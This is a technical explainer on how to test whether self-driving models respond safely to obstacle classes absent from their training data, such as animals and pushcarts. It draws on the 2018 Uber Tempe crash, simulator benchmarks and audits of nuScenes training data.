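# How to test whether driving models generalise to unseen obstacles such as animals and pushcarts

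## How driving models deal with obstacles

A driving model is a learned program that turns sensor data, or a description of the scene, into a path, a steering angle and a speed. Engineers call the part that chooses these outputs the driving policy. They train it on recorded or simulated driving, which contains many cars, cyclists and pedestrians, fewer deer, and perhaps no pigs or pushcarts. A policy generalises to unseen obstacles if it responds safely to an obstacle class (a kind of thing that can block the road) that was absent from its training data.

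Whether a given model does this has to be tested, and the tester has to know what other systems are in the car. A vehicle may stop in front of a boar because the model planned a stop, because a separate emergency brake activated, or because the car in front stopped.

### Modular systems, end-to-end policies and vision-language-action models

A modular system splits driving into stages. A detector draws a three-dimensional box around each thing the sensors pick up, and a classifier labels the box from a fixed list of categories such as vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle. A prediction module estimates where each box will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path that keeps clear of those positions, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, ran about thirty modules, according to *A Survey of End-to-End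 Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). The design makes faults easy to trace because engineers can check the output of each stage.

A modular system handles unfamiliar objects poorly because it depends on a list of detectable objects. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls onto the road. The car should slow down in a residential street because a child may run after the ball, but braking hard on a motorway may cause a rear-end crash. A modular system can make this distinction only after perception engineers have added "ball" to the list and control engineers have given it a different penalty in each setting. Engineers have to do the same for deer, pigs and pushcarts. Later stages cannot recover information that an object's bounding box and label leave out.

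An end-to-end policy replaces the whole chain with one learned model. Engineers usually train it by imitation learning. They record sensor data and a human driver's steering, acceleration and braking, then adjust the network until it reproduces the driver's actions. The network doesn't depend on a list of objects, so it can use any visual pattern that helps. In darkness, for instance, it could use headlight reflections on other objects to respond to a hidden car. Tesla favours this design. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasted it with rivals' modular, sensor-heavy systems in a post that Teslarati covered in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

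However, imitation learning does not guarantee that a model will respond sensibly to an unfamiliar obstacle such as a pig. Most recorded driving is straight and steady, so a network that minimises its average error can do well on these common cases and badly on rare ones. Tampuu and colleagues cite work in which more training data reduced generalisation for this reason. The network may also learn a shortcut by relying on a cue, such as a warning sign, that accompanies braking in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Five years later, in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues still described the generalisation of policies trained this way as fragile in rare situations.

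A vision-language-action model starts from a network that has already learned from large collections of images and text, and adds driving as an output. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

*a* = *H*(*F*(*x*))

Here *x* is the input (camera images, sometimes lidar data, a route instruction, the car's own speed), *F* is the pretrained vision-language model, and *H* is a component that converts *F*'s internal state into an action *a*. The action is often a list of waypoints, the positions the car should reach at successive moments. Such a model can also describe the scene in words. Some designs use one network for everything, while others pair a slow vision-language model, which gives guidance, with a fast planner that produces the path.

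Commercial systems mix these designs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, alongside a slower vision-language model that it trained using Google's Gemini. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, but the slower model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or choose another route. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a vision-language model alone reacts too slowly to steer a car from moment to moment and judges positions and distances too poorly. Both are the developer's accounts of its own product, and neither gives a measured success rate on unfamiliar obstacles.

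### Sensors and emergency braking

A camera records colour and texture, which help to distinguish a pig from a sandbag, but a single image does not directly measure distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and computes distance from the time each reflection takes to return. The resulting points trace an object's shape, whether or not a classifier can identify the object. Lidar also works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Radar works similarly but uses radio waves. It measures speed well and works well in rain and fog.

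Small animals are still hard to detect. A pig half a metre tall spans less than 0.3 degrees from top to bottom at a distance of 100 metres, so very few laser beams may hit it.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate safety function that monitors the road ahead and brakes when a collision is imminent. It is now almost universal on new cars in the United States. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have met a pledge to fit AEB to at least 95% of their light vehicles. IIHS currently tests AEB using a passenger car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, and has another test for pedestrians.

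The coming federal standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) covers vehicles ahead and pedestrians but not deer, pigs or pushcarts, so a car can pass all the tests without braking for any of these. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. Preliminary tests on 2025 models had shown that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. AEB also complicates any test of the policy, because a successful stop with AEB on is evidence about the whole car. Only the logs can show whether the policy had begun to brake by itself.

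### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from a recording, and the tester scores that path against the recording, typically against what the human driver did. The recording continues unchanged whatever path the model plans, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, which needs a simulator or a real car, the model's action changes what happens next.

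If a policy starts to brake for a pushcart half a second late, the delay appears in an open-loop test as a modest error in the planned path, because the next image still comes from the human's car, which slowed in time. In a closed-loop test at 20 metres per second, the same delay leaves the car 10 metres closer to the cart than it should be, and the policy has to respond to a view that careful human drivers seldom produced. Tampuu and colleagues call this problem distribution shift, in which the model's own decisions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. An unfamiliar obstacle makes this shift more likely, so a good open-loop score is weak evidence that the car would have stopped.

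### Three routes to handling an unknown object

A driving model can detect that space is occupied without identifying the object there. A network divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts which ones contain something. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) explains that overturned vehicles and fallen rubble do not fit a detector's fixed list of object types, whereas a grid can represent the shape of any physical structure. Tesla adopted the idea early, and in 2022 Elluswamy presented occupancy networks as "our approach to solve general obstacle detection" in a post that Teslarati reproduced.

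An accurate grid should be enough for a large, stationary object in the lane, but a trained network produces the grid, and training can leave gaps in it. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) reports that mainstream versions of these networks, which also predict a class for each cell, tend to assign unknown objects to known categories and may miss them altogether. A pig is low and often dark, so its cells could merge with the road surface. A pushcart with a thin tubular frame returns few laser points, so the grid may contain the load but omit the handles. A deer's movement is harder to deal with than its shape. A deer on the verge occupies cells beside the lane, so a planner that avoids only occupied cells will drive past at full speed, although the animal can be in front of the car a second later.

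A system can also treat an unknown object as something similar from its training data. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to do this, because it must assign even a pig to one of those classes when none of them is for pigs. An end-to-end policy can do it without labels when an unfamiliar shape produces much the same internal activity as a familiar one. This often leads to the right action, such as braking for a pig as if it were a large dog.

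When a driving model matches an unfamiliar obstacle to the nearest class it knows, it also predicts that the obstacle will behave like that class. If it classifies a deer as a pedestrian, it may predict walking pace for an animal that bounds. It may classify a pig lying in the road as a bag or a piece of cardboard, which a car can drive over. A pushcart resembles a bicycle, and bicycles usually travel along the lane, but a man with a cart may be crossing it on foot. The match can also change from moment to moment as the angle of view changes.

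Finally, the system may draw on pretraining. Text and images from the web contain a lot of information about deer, including that one deer on the road is often followed by others. A vision-language-action model could in principle use this to slow down for a second deer before it appears, which a system relying only on an occupancy grid could not do.

A model that can describe an obstacle correctly may still fail to avoid it. It may output "a pig on the road" and plan a path straight through the pig. It may identify the animal but misjudge its distance, or reach the right answer too late to brake. Photographs of pigs in daylight farmyards are poor preparation for recognising a dark shape at the edge of the headlights. A model may also mistake a loaded pushcart at the kerb for a market stall and not expect it to move. If a model saw thousands of deer in web images during pretraining, deer are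 not strictly an unseen class for it. This problem, known as pretraining leakage, complicates any claim that the model generalises to unseen obstacles.

One system may use all of these routes at once, and a single successful stop does not reveal which of them produced it.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, with a human operator at the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

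This modular system, typical of its time, labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to assign the object a presumed goal. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The system forecast movement from the object's goal and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed.

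| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | None |
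| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert; plans a gentle slowdown |

The system detected the woman early enough to stop but did not forecast her path correctly. At 5.6 seconds before impact she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let the deceleration increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, a car at 44 mph needs a little over 40 metres to stop. The woman was moving steadily from left to right across the lanes, but the system discarded the record of that movement each time it gave her a new label. When a label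 lasted for a moment, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the system used the goal it assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle" and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds it labelled her "other" and again treated her as stationary, so the planner chose a path around her on the right, the side towards which she was walking.

Three tenths of a second later, that path was no longer possible. Based on the logged speeds, about 22 metres remained, roughly half the distance the car needed to stop under Uber's braking limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The slight drop in speed in the log began as the car approached a planned right turn at the next junction.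 The car hit her at about 39 mph.

The changing labels kept the system from recognising the conflict for more than four seconds, and the pause delayed its response by another second. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

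Neither a person nor a bicycle was new to the software, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. But the designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and the system never assigned a stable label to a person on foot beside a wheeled frame, a description that also fits someone with a pushcart. Current end-to-end policies usually have no rule that erases an object's history, so the Tempe log cannot show how often they would fail. But it does show that a car can detect an obstacle in good time and still predict its movement wrongly. A test with a stationary dummy would miss this error.

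The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system drove, because the Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a straight walk at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

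Uber then changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, removed the one-second pause, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash recording through a September 2018 version of the software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a single recording of a crash its engineers had already studied, and the new version contained other changes too. The result suggests that the revised software could handle this crossing, but it doesn't show how the software would have dealt with a person pushing anything else.

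## State the claim so that a test could refute it

The claim "the model handles animals it has never seen" is too vague for a test to refute. If the car hits a pig, the developer can answer that the road was too dark, that the claim was about larger animals, or that slowing before the impact counts as handling the pig. Before the first run, the tester needs a claim that rules out these answers.

Published claims can be just as loose. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving policy in which a vision-language model reasons about the scene and sends written instructions to a second model that steers. The paper concludes that the reasoning "improves generalization in long-tail scenarios", meaning rare ones. Its evidence is a gain of 8.04 points in driving score over an earlier model, SimLingo, on 11 scenario types from an existing benchmark, such as construction sites and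 accidents that block a lane. (Driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction.) The benchmark runs in the CARLA driving simulator, and CARLA benchmarks typically test models on the same scenarios they trained on (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026). When *Fail2Drive*, the paper that makes this point, tested SimLingo on new obstacles, layouts and situations, the model's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. A gain on the older scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle an unseen obstacle such as a pig.

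### What "unseen" means

An obstacle is unseen only in relation to a particular set of data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, call an input *x* with label *y* a corner case if

*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0

where *P* is the distribution of the training data. By this definition a pig stops being a corner case once engineers add enough pigs to the data, however rarely drivers meet one. How odd a situation looks to a person doesn't matter. An older taxonomy listed traffic jams as anomalies, although some commercial systems drove only in traffic jams.

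A model may also have learned from several datasets. *BridgeVLA++* (2026), which concerns a robot arm, tests objects from categories "unseen in the robot training data", but the model could still have seen those categories in pretraining. Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on their benchmark's scenarios but allow pretraining on anything else, because they consider leakage from pretraining impractical to trace. Both rules are reasonable for a benchmark, but neither justifies saying that a model has "never seen" a class of obstacle. The claim should list the datasets that a training-data audit has searched for that class.

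### A template for the claim

A testable claim can take this form:

> Version *V* of the policy, with sensors *S* and trained on data *D* that contain no example of class *C*, will make response *R* to an example of *C* in at least *p*% of runs at speed *v* and in light *L*. This rate will be at most *d* percentage points below its rate for a familiar obstacle *K* at the same place.

The version matters because an update can change the behaviour, as Uber's update did after the Tempe crash. The sensors matter because models rely on them differently. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) masked the inputs of wheeled robots one at a time and found that one model depended more on data about the robot's own state and another more on the camera. A result with one set of sensors may therefore not hold for another.

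Lighting and location can affect a driving model's success more than the type of obstacle does. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested driving policies in a simulator built from real recordings. Replacing cars with animals reduced success by about 10% on average, while switching from day to night or from countryside to city reduced it by about 31% each. The effects are not additive. Night and city together reduced success by 28.6%, less than either alone, so a tester who has run only a pig in a dark city cannot subtract the effect of darkness afterwards.

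Speed changes the task because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it more than triples between 50 and 90 km/h. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) included speeds of up to 90 km/h in its out-of-distribution test because the model had trained at urban speeds, and its training had not included such long braking distances.

The tester also has to choose the measure of success in advance. In four simulated towns that were new to the models, the policy in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) succeeded in 5.8% of tasks, compared with 14.3% for a rival. But its average collision speed was lower, at 4.9 km/h compared with the rival's 10.8 km/h. Someone who picked the measure after seeing these results could conclude that either one was better.

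The template has both a threshold and a comparison because each can mislead without the other. In *Fail2Drive*, an older camera-based model called TCP had a smaller generalisation gap than PlanT 2.0, a privileged planner (it receives the true positions of objects from the simulator), but drove far worse. TCP lost only 0.8% of its driving score when the situations became unfamiliar, but it had scored just 24.7 out of 100 in the familiar ones. PlanT 2.0 lost 16.5% and still scored 73.3.

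### Five kinds of novelty

An obstacle can be new in several ways, and each makes a different demand on the model.

| What is new | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An example of a known class | A brown cow, after training on black-and-white cows | Recognise the same thing with a different appearance |
| The class | A pig, after training without pigs | Respond to something it never learned to label |
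| The shape or size | A cart stacked higher than the man pushing it, after training on empty carts | Judge how much space the obstacle takes up |
| The way of moving | A deer that turns back halfway, after training on deer that cross in a straight line | Revise its prediction of the path |
| The manoeuvre | Sheep across both lanes, after training in which one lane was always free | Stop and wait instead of driving round |

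The first two rows are easy to confuse. *CODA* (2022), a collection of difficult objects from real recordings, counts an object as novel if it belongs to no common class or is a new instance of a common class. A high score on a test that mixes the two may come mostly from unusual-looking cars.

Some obstacles are new in both class and shape. Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced crossing pedestrians with animals. Two models, HiP-AD and TransFuser++, were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. All four animals were new classes, but the pigs and crocodiles also differed from pedestrians in shape. A test with pigs alone could not have separated the effect of a new class from the effect of a new shape.

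A model can fail because a familiar object moves in an unfamiliar way or because the situation requires an unfamiliar manoeuvre. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the test car's right of way at a junction. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often, although cars were familiar to both models. The largest losses came when the model needed a manoeuvre it had rarely or never seen, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. In those cases, a score combining driving score and success rate fell by an average of 53.6% for the four best models, compared with 7.2% when they had to slow or stop for something that only looked or behaved differently.

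*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in robotics. The study starts from a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and changes one thing at a time. A change is visual if it alters the images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now act differently. In 885 trials with a robot arm, models generally coped better with purely visual changes than with behavioural ones. Results on different visual changes correlated at 0.84 across models, while results from different categories correlated at only 0.02. These figures are rough because the study compared only a handful of models, but they give no reason to infer one kind of generalisation from another. The definition of a behavioural change also applies to driving. If a careful driver would treat the new obstacle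 differently from the familiar one, the test involves a new manoeuvre as well as a new object.

A new city is another kind of novelty, and driving well there establishes none of the five, because the city may contain only familiar cars and pedestrians. A policy can also fail there for reasons unrelated to the streets. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested planners in cities absent from their training data, and one planner did especially badly in Munich, where most scenarios involved complex pedestrian interactions that its training had not included. A new vehicle type is also a separate kind of novelty, because it changes the camera positions and the braking. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues likewise list a new robot body separately from a new object.

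### The correct response

The right response depends more on where an obstacle is and where it may go than on its name. The car should *stop* if the obstacle blocks its path and there is no safe way round. It should *slow* for something that may enter the lane, such as a deer on the verge, or that is moving slowly ahead, such as a man with a cart. It should *go round* if there is enough room and the neighbouring lane will stay clear for long enough. It should *ignore* an object that is out of its path or harmless to drive over.

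Each response needs a measurable limit. A tester might require the car to stop at least 2 metres from the object, to leave 1.5 metres when passing it, or to stay within 5% of the speed it drives on the same road without the object. These limits can decide the result. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. The model still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which the simulator penalised. Without a stated stopping distance, the claim that the car "stops for damaged signs" could be judged true or false on the same data.

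The response must also be possible. Gerstenecker and colleagues checked whether their new routes were solvable by running a rule-based reference driver through them, and it succeeded on 95.3%. Without such a check, a tester may blame the policy for a crash that no driver could have avoided.

Regulation will not set these limits. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). When one expert proposed counting animals as road users, others asked whether cars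 would then have to respond to insects.

To pass, a model must respond safely to an obstacle, not just detect it. In one *Fail2Drive* run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle. PlanT 2.0 does not need to detect obstacles because it gets their positions from the simulator, yet its combined score fell by 69.5% on fully blocked roads. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) treats detection and response as parts of one driving task.

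Correct detection isn't always necessary for safe driving either. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often misjudged which way an oddly parked car was facing, but sometimes drove round it safely. The tester should score what the car did, and record what the model detected to help explain failures.

A policy that brakes for everything would pass every test in which the right response is to stop, but it would also cause rear-end crashes. The tester therefore needs negative controls, in which the right response is to keep driving normally. PlanT 2.0 failed one when it swerved round a mailbox on the centreline that did not block its path. In such scenarios, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10% slower on average. The claim should set separate thresholds for obstacles and controls, since a policy that always stops would score 100% on obstacles and 0% on controls, and the 50% average would not show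 which kind of test it failed.

### Rival explanations of a success

A safe stop in front of a pushcart supports the claim only if the tester can rule out other reasons for it.

| Rival explanation | How it produces a safe stop | Test that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier exposure | The model met pushcarts in its driving data or in pretraining | Search the data, then train a version without the class |
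| A shortcut | The model reacts to a nearby cue, such as a warning sign | Remove the cue and keep the obstacle, then do the reverse |
| General slowness | The model drives slowly everywhere and so has time to stop | Run the same road without the obstacle and compare speeds |
| Another layer or a human | Emergency braking or the safety driver stops the car | Log the source of every brake command, and switch off other layers where this is safe |
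| Chance | The obstacle moves away, or one lucky run went well | Fix the threshold and number of runs in advance, then repeat |

A driving model's success can depend entirely on a shortcut. On routes with a construction site, removing the main warning sign cut TransFuser++'s combined score from 33.15 to zero. Removing the traffic cones cut PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to zero, although the large warning sign remained and the simulator still supplied every object's position. The two models relied on different cues, so a tester has to remove the cues one at a time.

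A policy that never reacted to a deer may appear to have avoided it because the deer happened to jump clear. The tester should calculate from the logs whether the car would have hit the deer without changing speed or course. To compare models, Mallak and Maalouf ran 100 episodes per condition with the same routes and random seeds, and corrected their statistical tests for the number of comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential method that checks results as they arrive, which can reduce the number of runs. The number needed depends on the threshold and the size of the gap the test has to detect.

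### From a single clip to a controlled test

The common forms of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. A single clip shows that the car stopped once. Every rival explanation remains open.
2. A collection of clips shows that it has happened more than once, but viewers don't know how many failures the developer left out.
3. A success rate on a standard benchmark includes the failures, but the model may have trained on the same kinds of scenario. The *SteerVLA* result belongs here.
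4. Repeated runs with a class that an audit did not find in the training data make earlier exposure less likely. Without a familiar obstacle for comparison, they cannot show whether a failure came from the new class or from a difficult road.
5. Repeated paired tests isolate the effect of the new obstacle, and negative controls expose needless braking. *Fail2Drive* comes close to this level, with three random seeds per model and unrestricted pretraining.
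6. Repeated paired tests on a model trained without the class, including in pretraining, give the strongest evidence. A second copy trained with the class shows how much the missing examples matter.

A controlled test in a simulator can establish a cause and still be a poor predictor of how a model drives on real roads, which is why Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. Outsiders usually cannot retrain a commercial model, so public claims by developers such as Wayve and Waabi have to rest on the lower levels unless the companies publish more.

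### A worked example with a pushcart

Suppose a developer says, "Our model handles pushcarts." A better draft would be, "Our model stops for people pushing carts, which were not in its training data." This names a response and a class but leaves out the data searched, the speed, the light and the standard for success. A testable version, with illustrative numbers, might read:

> Version 4.2 uses six cameras and no lidar, and an audit found no pushcarts in its training data. In the test, the car approaches at 50 km/h, and when it is 40 metres away a man pushes a loaded cart off the kerb and halts in its lane. With emergency braking switched off, the car will stop at least 2 metres short of him in at least 95% of runs by day and at least 95% under street lights. In each light, this success rate will be at most 5 percentage points below the rate for a man pushing a bicycle, which was in the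 training data. When the cart stands on the pavement, the car will stay within 5% of its speed on the empty road in at least 95% of runs.

A car that reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it can pass the test. From 80 km/h it would need about 52 metres, which would make the same test impossible to pass.

With enough runs, the tester can now interpret each result. If the car stops for 97% of bicycles and 82% of carts, the policy has failed to generalise to the cart. If it stops for 82% of both, the claim still fails, but the policy has a general problem with people who step off the kerb. If it stops for 97% of both but also brakes hard for most carts on the pavement, the claim fails on the negative control. A pass on every condition would support the claim for this cart, at this speed and in these two kinds of light. The audit covered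 only the driving data, so the model could still have learned about pushcarts in pretraining.

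## Check that the obstacle was absent from the training data

The weakest part of a claim about unseen obstacles is usually that the model never saw them in training. A developer can measure stopping distances in an afternoon, but showing that no pushcart appears in the training data means searching millions of video frames. Most developers can quickly search only the labels.

The term "zero-shot" does not show that the obstacle was absent from the training data either. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports zero-shot results on recordings from a van driven along a controlled route in Wisconsin while a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart crossed its path. The researchers called the results zero-shot because they had not fine-tuned their model on those recordings. The term did not mean that pedestrians were new to the model.

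### Labels and footage in nuScenes

An obstacle class can appear in a dataset's footage even if it is missing from the labels. This matters most for policies trained by imitation, which learn from the images and the driver's actions. If the driver slowed for a dog, the training data includes an example of that behaviour, even if nobody labelled the dog.

Many research models train on the public dataset nuScenes, which contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with labelled boxes in 23 classes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). One class is "animal". Another, "pushable_pullable", covers things that a pedestrian can push or pull, such as shopping trolleys, wheelbarrows and wheeled bins. The detection benchmark reduces the 23 classes to ten and does not score these two, which it assigns to "void" along with prams, wheelchairs and debris.

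| nuScenes class | Labelled boxes | Share of all boxes | Scored in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 42.30% | Yes |
| Pushable or pullable object | 24,605 | 2.11% | No |
| Bicycle | 11,859 | 1.02% | Yes |
| Debris | 3,016 | 0.26% | No |
| Pram | 1,072 | 0.09% | No |
| Animal | 787 | 0.07% | No |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.04% | No |

These counts come from a data card, *NuScenes Dataset*, which gives a total of about 1.17 million boxes. Caesar and colleagues give 1.4 million. The totals probably differ because the organisers withhold the labels for the test scenes. Scale AI, the company that drew the boxes, gives the same figures for cars, adults and trailers on its page *nuScenes by Motional*.

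Caesar and colleagues say they removed classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations from the nuScenes benchmark. That explains why animals were left out, but not why pushable objects were, since these have twice as many boxes as bicycles, a class they kept. Someone who read only the benchmark's list of ten classes could wrongly conclude that a model trained on nuScenes had no shopping trolleys in its training data.

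Each box marks one object in one frame, and annotators labelled two frames per second. An animal in view for a whole scene would collect about 40 boxes, so the 787 animal boxes could come from as few as 20 animals. The animal label covers both dogs and deer, and the pushable class covers both moving handcarts and bins at the kerb.

Other datasets and studies also leave out or merge rare classes. *DrivIng* (2026) labels 12 categories, including animals, but omits animals from its detection task because there were too few. *SalienDet* (2023), a study of how detectors handle unknown objects, excludes animals for the same reason and merges pushable objects with debris. Waymo's open dataset includes "ground animal" and "bird" in its segmentation labels, but labels individual instances only for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. When a task leaves out animals, they can still appear in the images.

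### How an "unseen" class gets into training

The nuScenes cameras record 12 images per second, but only about one in six is labelled, and the dataset's makers released the unlabelled images too. Annotators also skipped objects that neither lidar nor radar had hit, which may include a distant deer that the camera can see. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), written by the dataset's makers, reports that their own checks found several missing annotations. They also chose some scenes because they contained rare classes such as animals, so nuScenes may well contain more animals than the same amount of ordinary driving.

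The camera-based perception model in *DriveZero* (2026) learned from web images and driving scenes. It needed no object labels because it was trained to reproduce the internal features of existing vision models. A search of DriveZero's own images would therefore miss obstacles that appeared only in the older models' training images. In *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*, Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) start from a general vision-language model, Qwen 3.5 2B. They argue that such pretraining helps a policy interpret rare or unseen scenes. This is a reason to choose such a model, but the pretraining also undermines a claim that the model has never seen a particular obstacle.

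How much pretraining leakage matters depends on what the test result is used to show. A road authority that only wants to know whether the car stops for deer need not care where the model learned about them. But leakage matters a great deal if a developer cites the result as evidence that the car will also stop for obstacles nobody has thought of, because those may be missing from the web images too.

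A policy may not learn to brake from exposure to pictures alone. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted obstacles into real driving images and tested whether vision-language-action models changed their plans. One model, ReCogDrive, barely reacted to standing animals. Showing it the animal raised the share of safe plans (those that avoid an at-fault collision and stay on the drivable area) by only 0.1 percentage points. After the researchers fine-tuned the model's action component on images with inserted pedestrians and cars, showing it the animal raised the share by 28.1 points, compared with 41.4 points for the kinds of obstacle used in the fine-tuning.

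The animals were "unseen" only in that the fine-tuning set contained none. The vision-language model inside ReCogDrive, which stayed frozen throughout, had probably been pretrained on many images of animals. If so, those images had not taught the policy to brake, but they may have helped it apply its new braking behaviour to animals. An audit should therefore count images of the class separately from examples of a driver responding to it.

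Training data without pushcarts may still contain similar obstacles, such as prams, trolleys, wheelchairs and people wheeling bicycles. A policy that stops for a pushcart after training on these has generalised, but less than "never seen" implies. The audit should list and count them so that readers can judge how different the pushcart was from the training data.

Developers often look for a model's failures and then train on synthetic scenes or clips of similar situations. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes scenes in which a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle. Its development set and sealed test set each contain 40 adult and 10 child events in every band of time to collision. Sealing the test set keeps those particular events out of training, but it does not make pedestrians an unseen class.

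The same practice can make a "never seen" claim out of date. If engineers add boar clips to the training data after a crash, the claim is false for the next version. With synthetic objects, a test may also use the same 3D model of a boar as the training scenes. Even an exotic animal is not a safe choice, since Waymo, for one, has generated scenes with elephants.

### Training and test data from the same places

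A test can also be too familiar if the model trained on the same stretch of road. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this overlap in two datasets used to train models that draw a local road map from sensor data. The table gives the share of samples recorded within 5 metres of a training sample.

| Dataset | Validation samples | Test samples |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original split | 79.4% | 85.5% |
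| nuScenes, split by location | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2, original split | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Argoverse 2, split by location | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The original splits separate the data by time, so the same parked car doesn't appear at the same spot in training and test data, as a fair test of object detection requires. But the cars revisited the same streets, so a mapping model could recognise a building or traffic sign and recall the road layout from training. When the researchers retrained existing methods on the location-based splits, some lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a score out of 100. Three years later, *MapLightning* (2026) used the location-based nuScenes split by default and found that another alternative split still had a 2.1% overlap.

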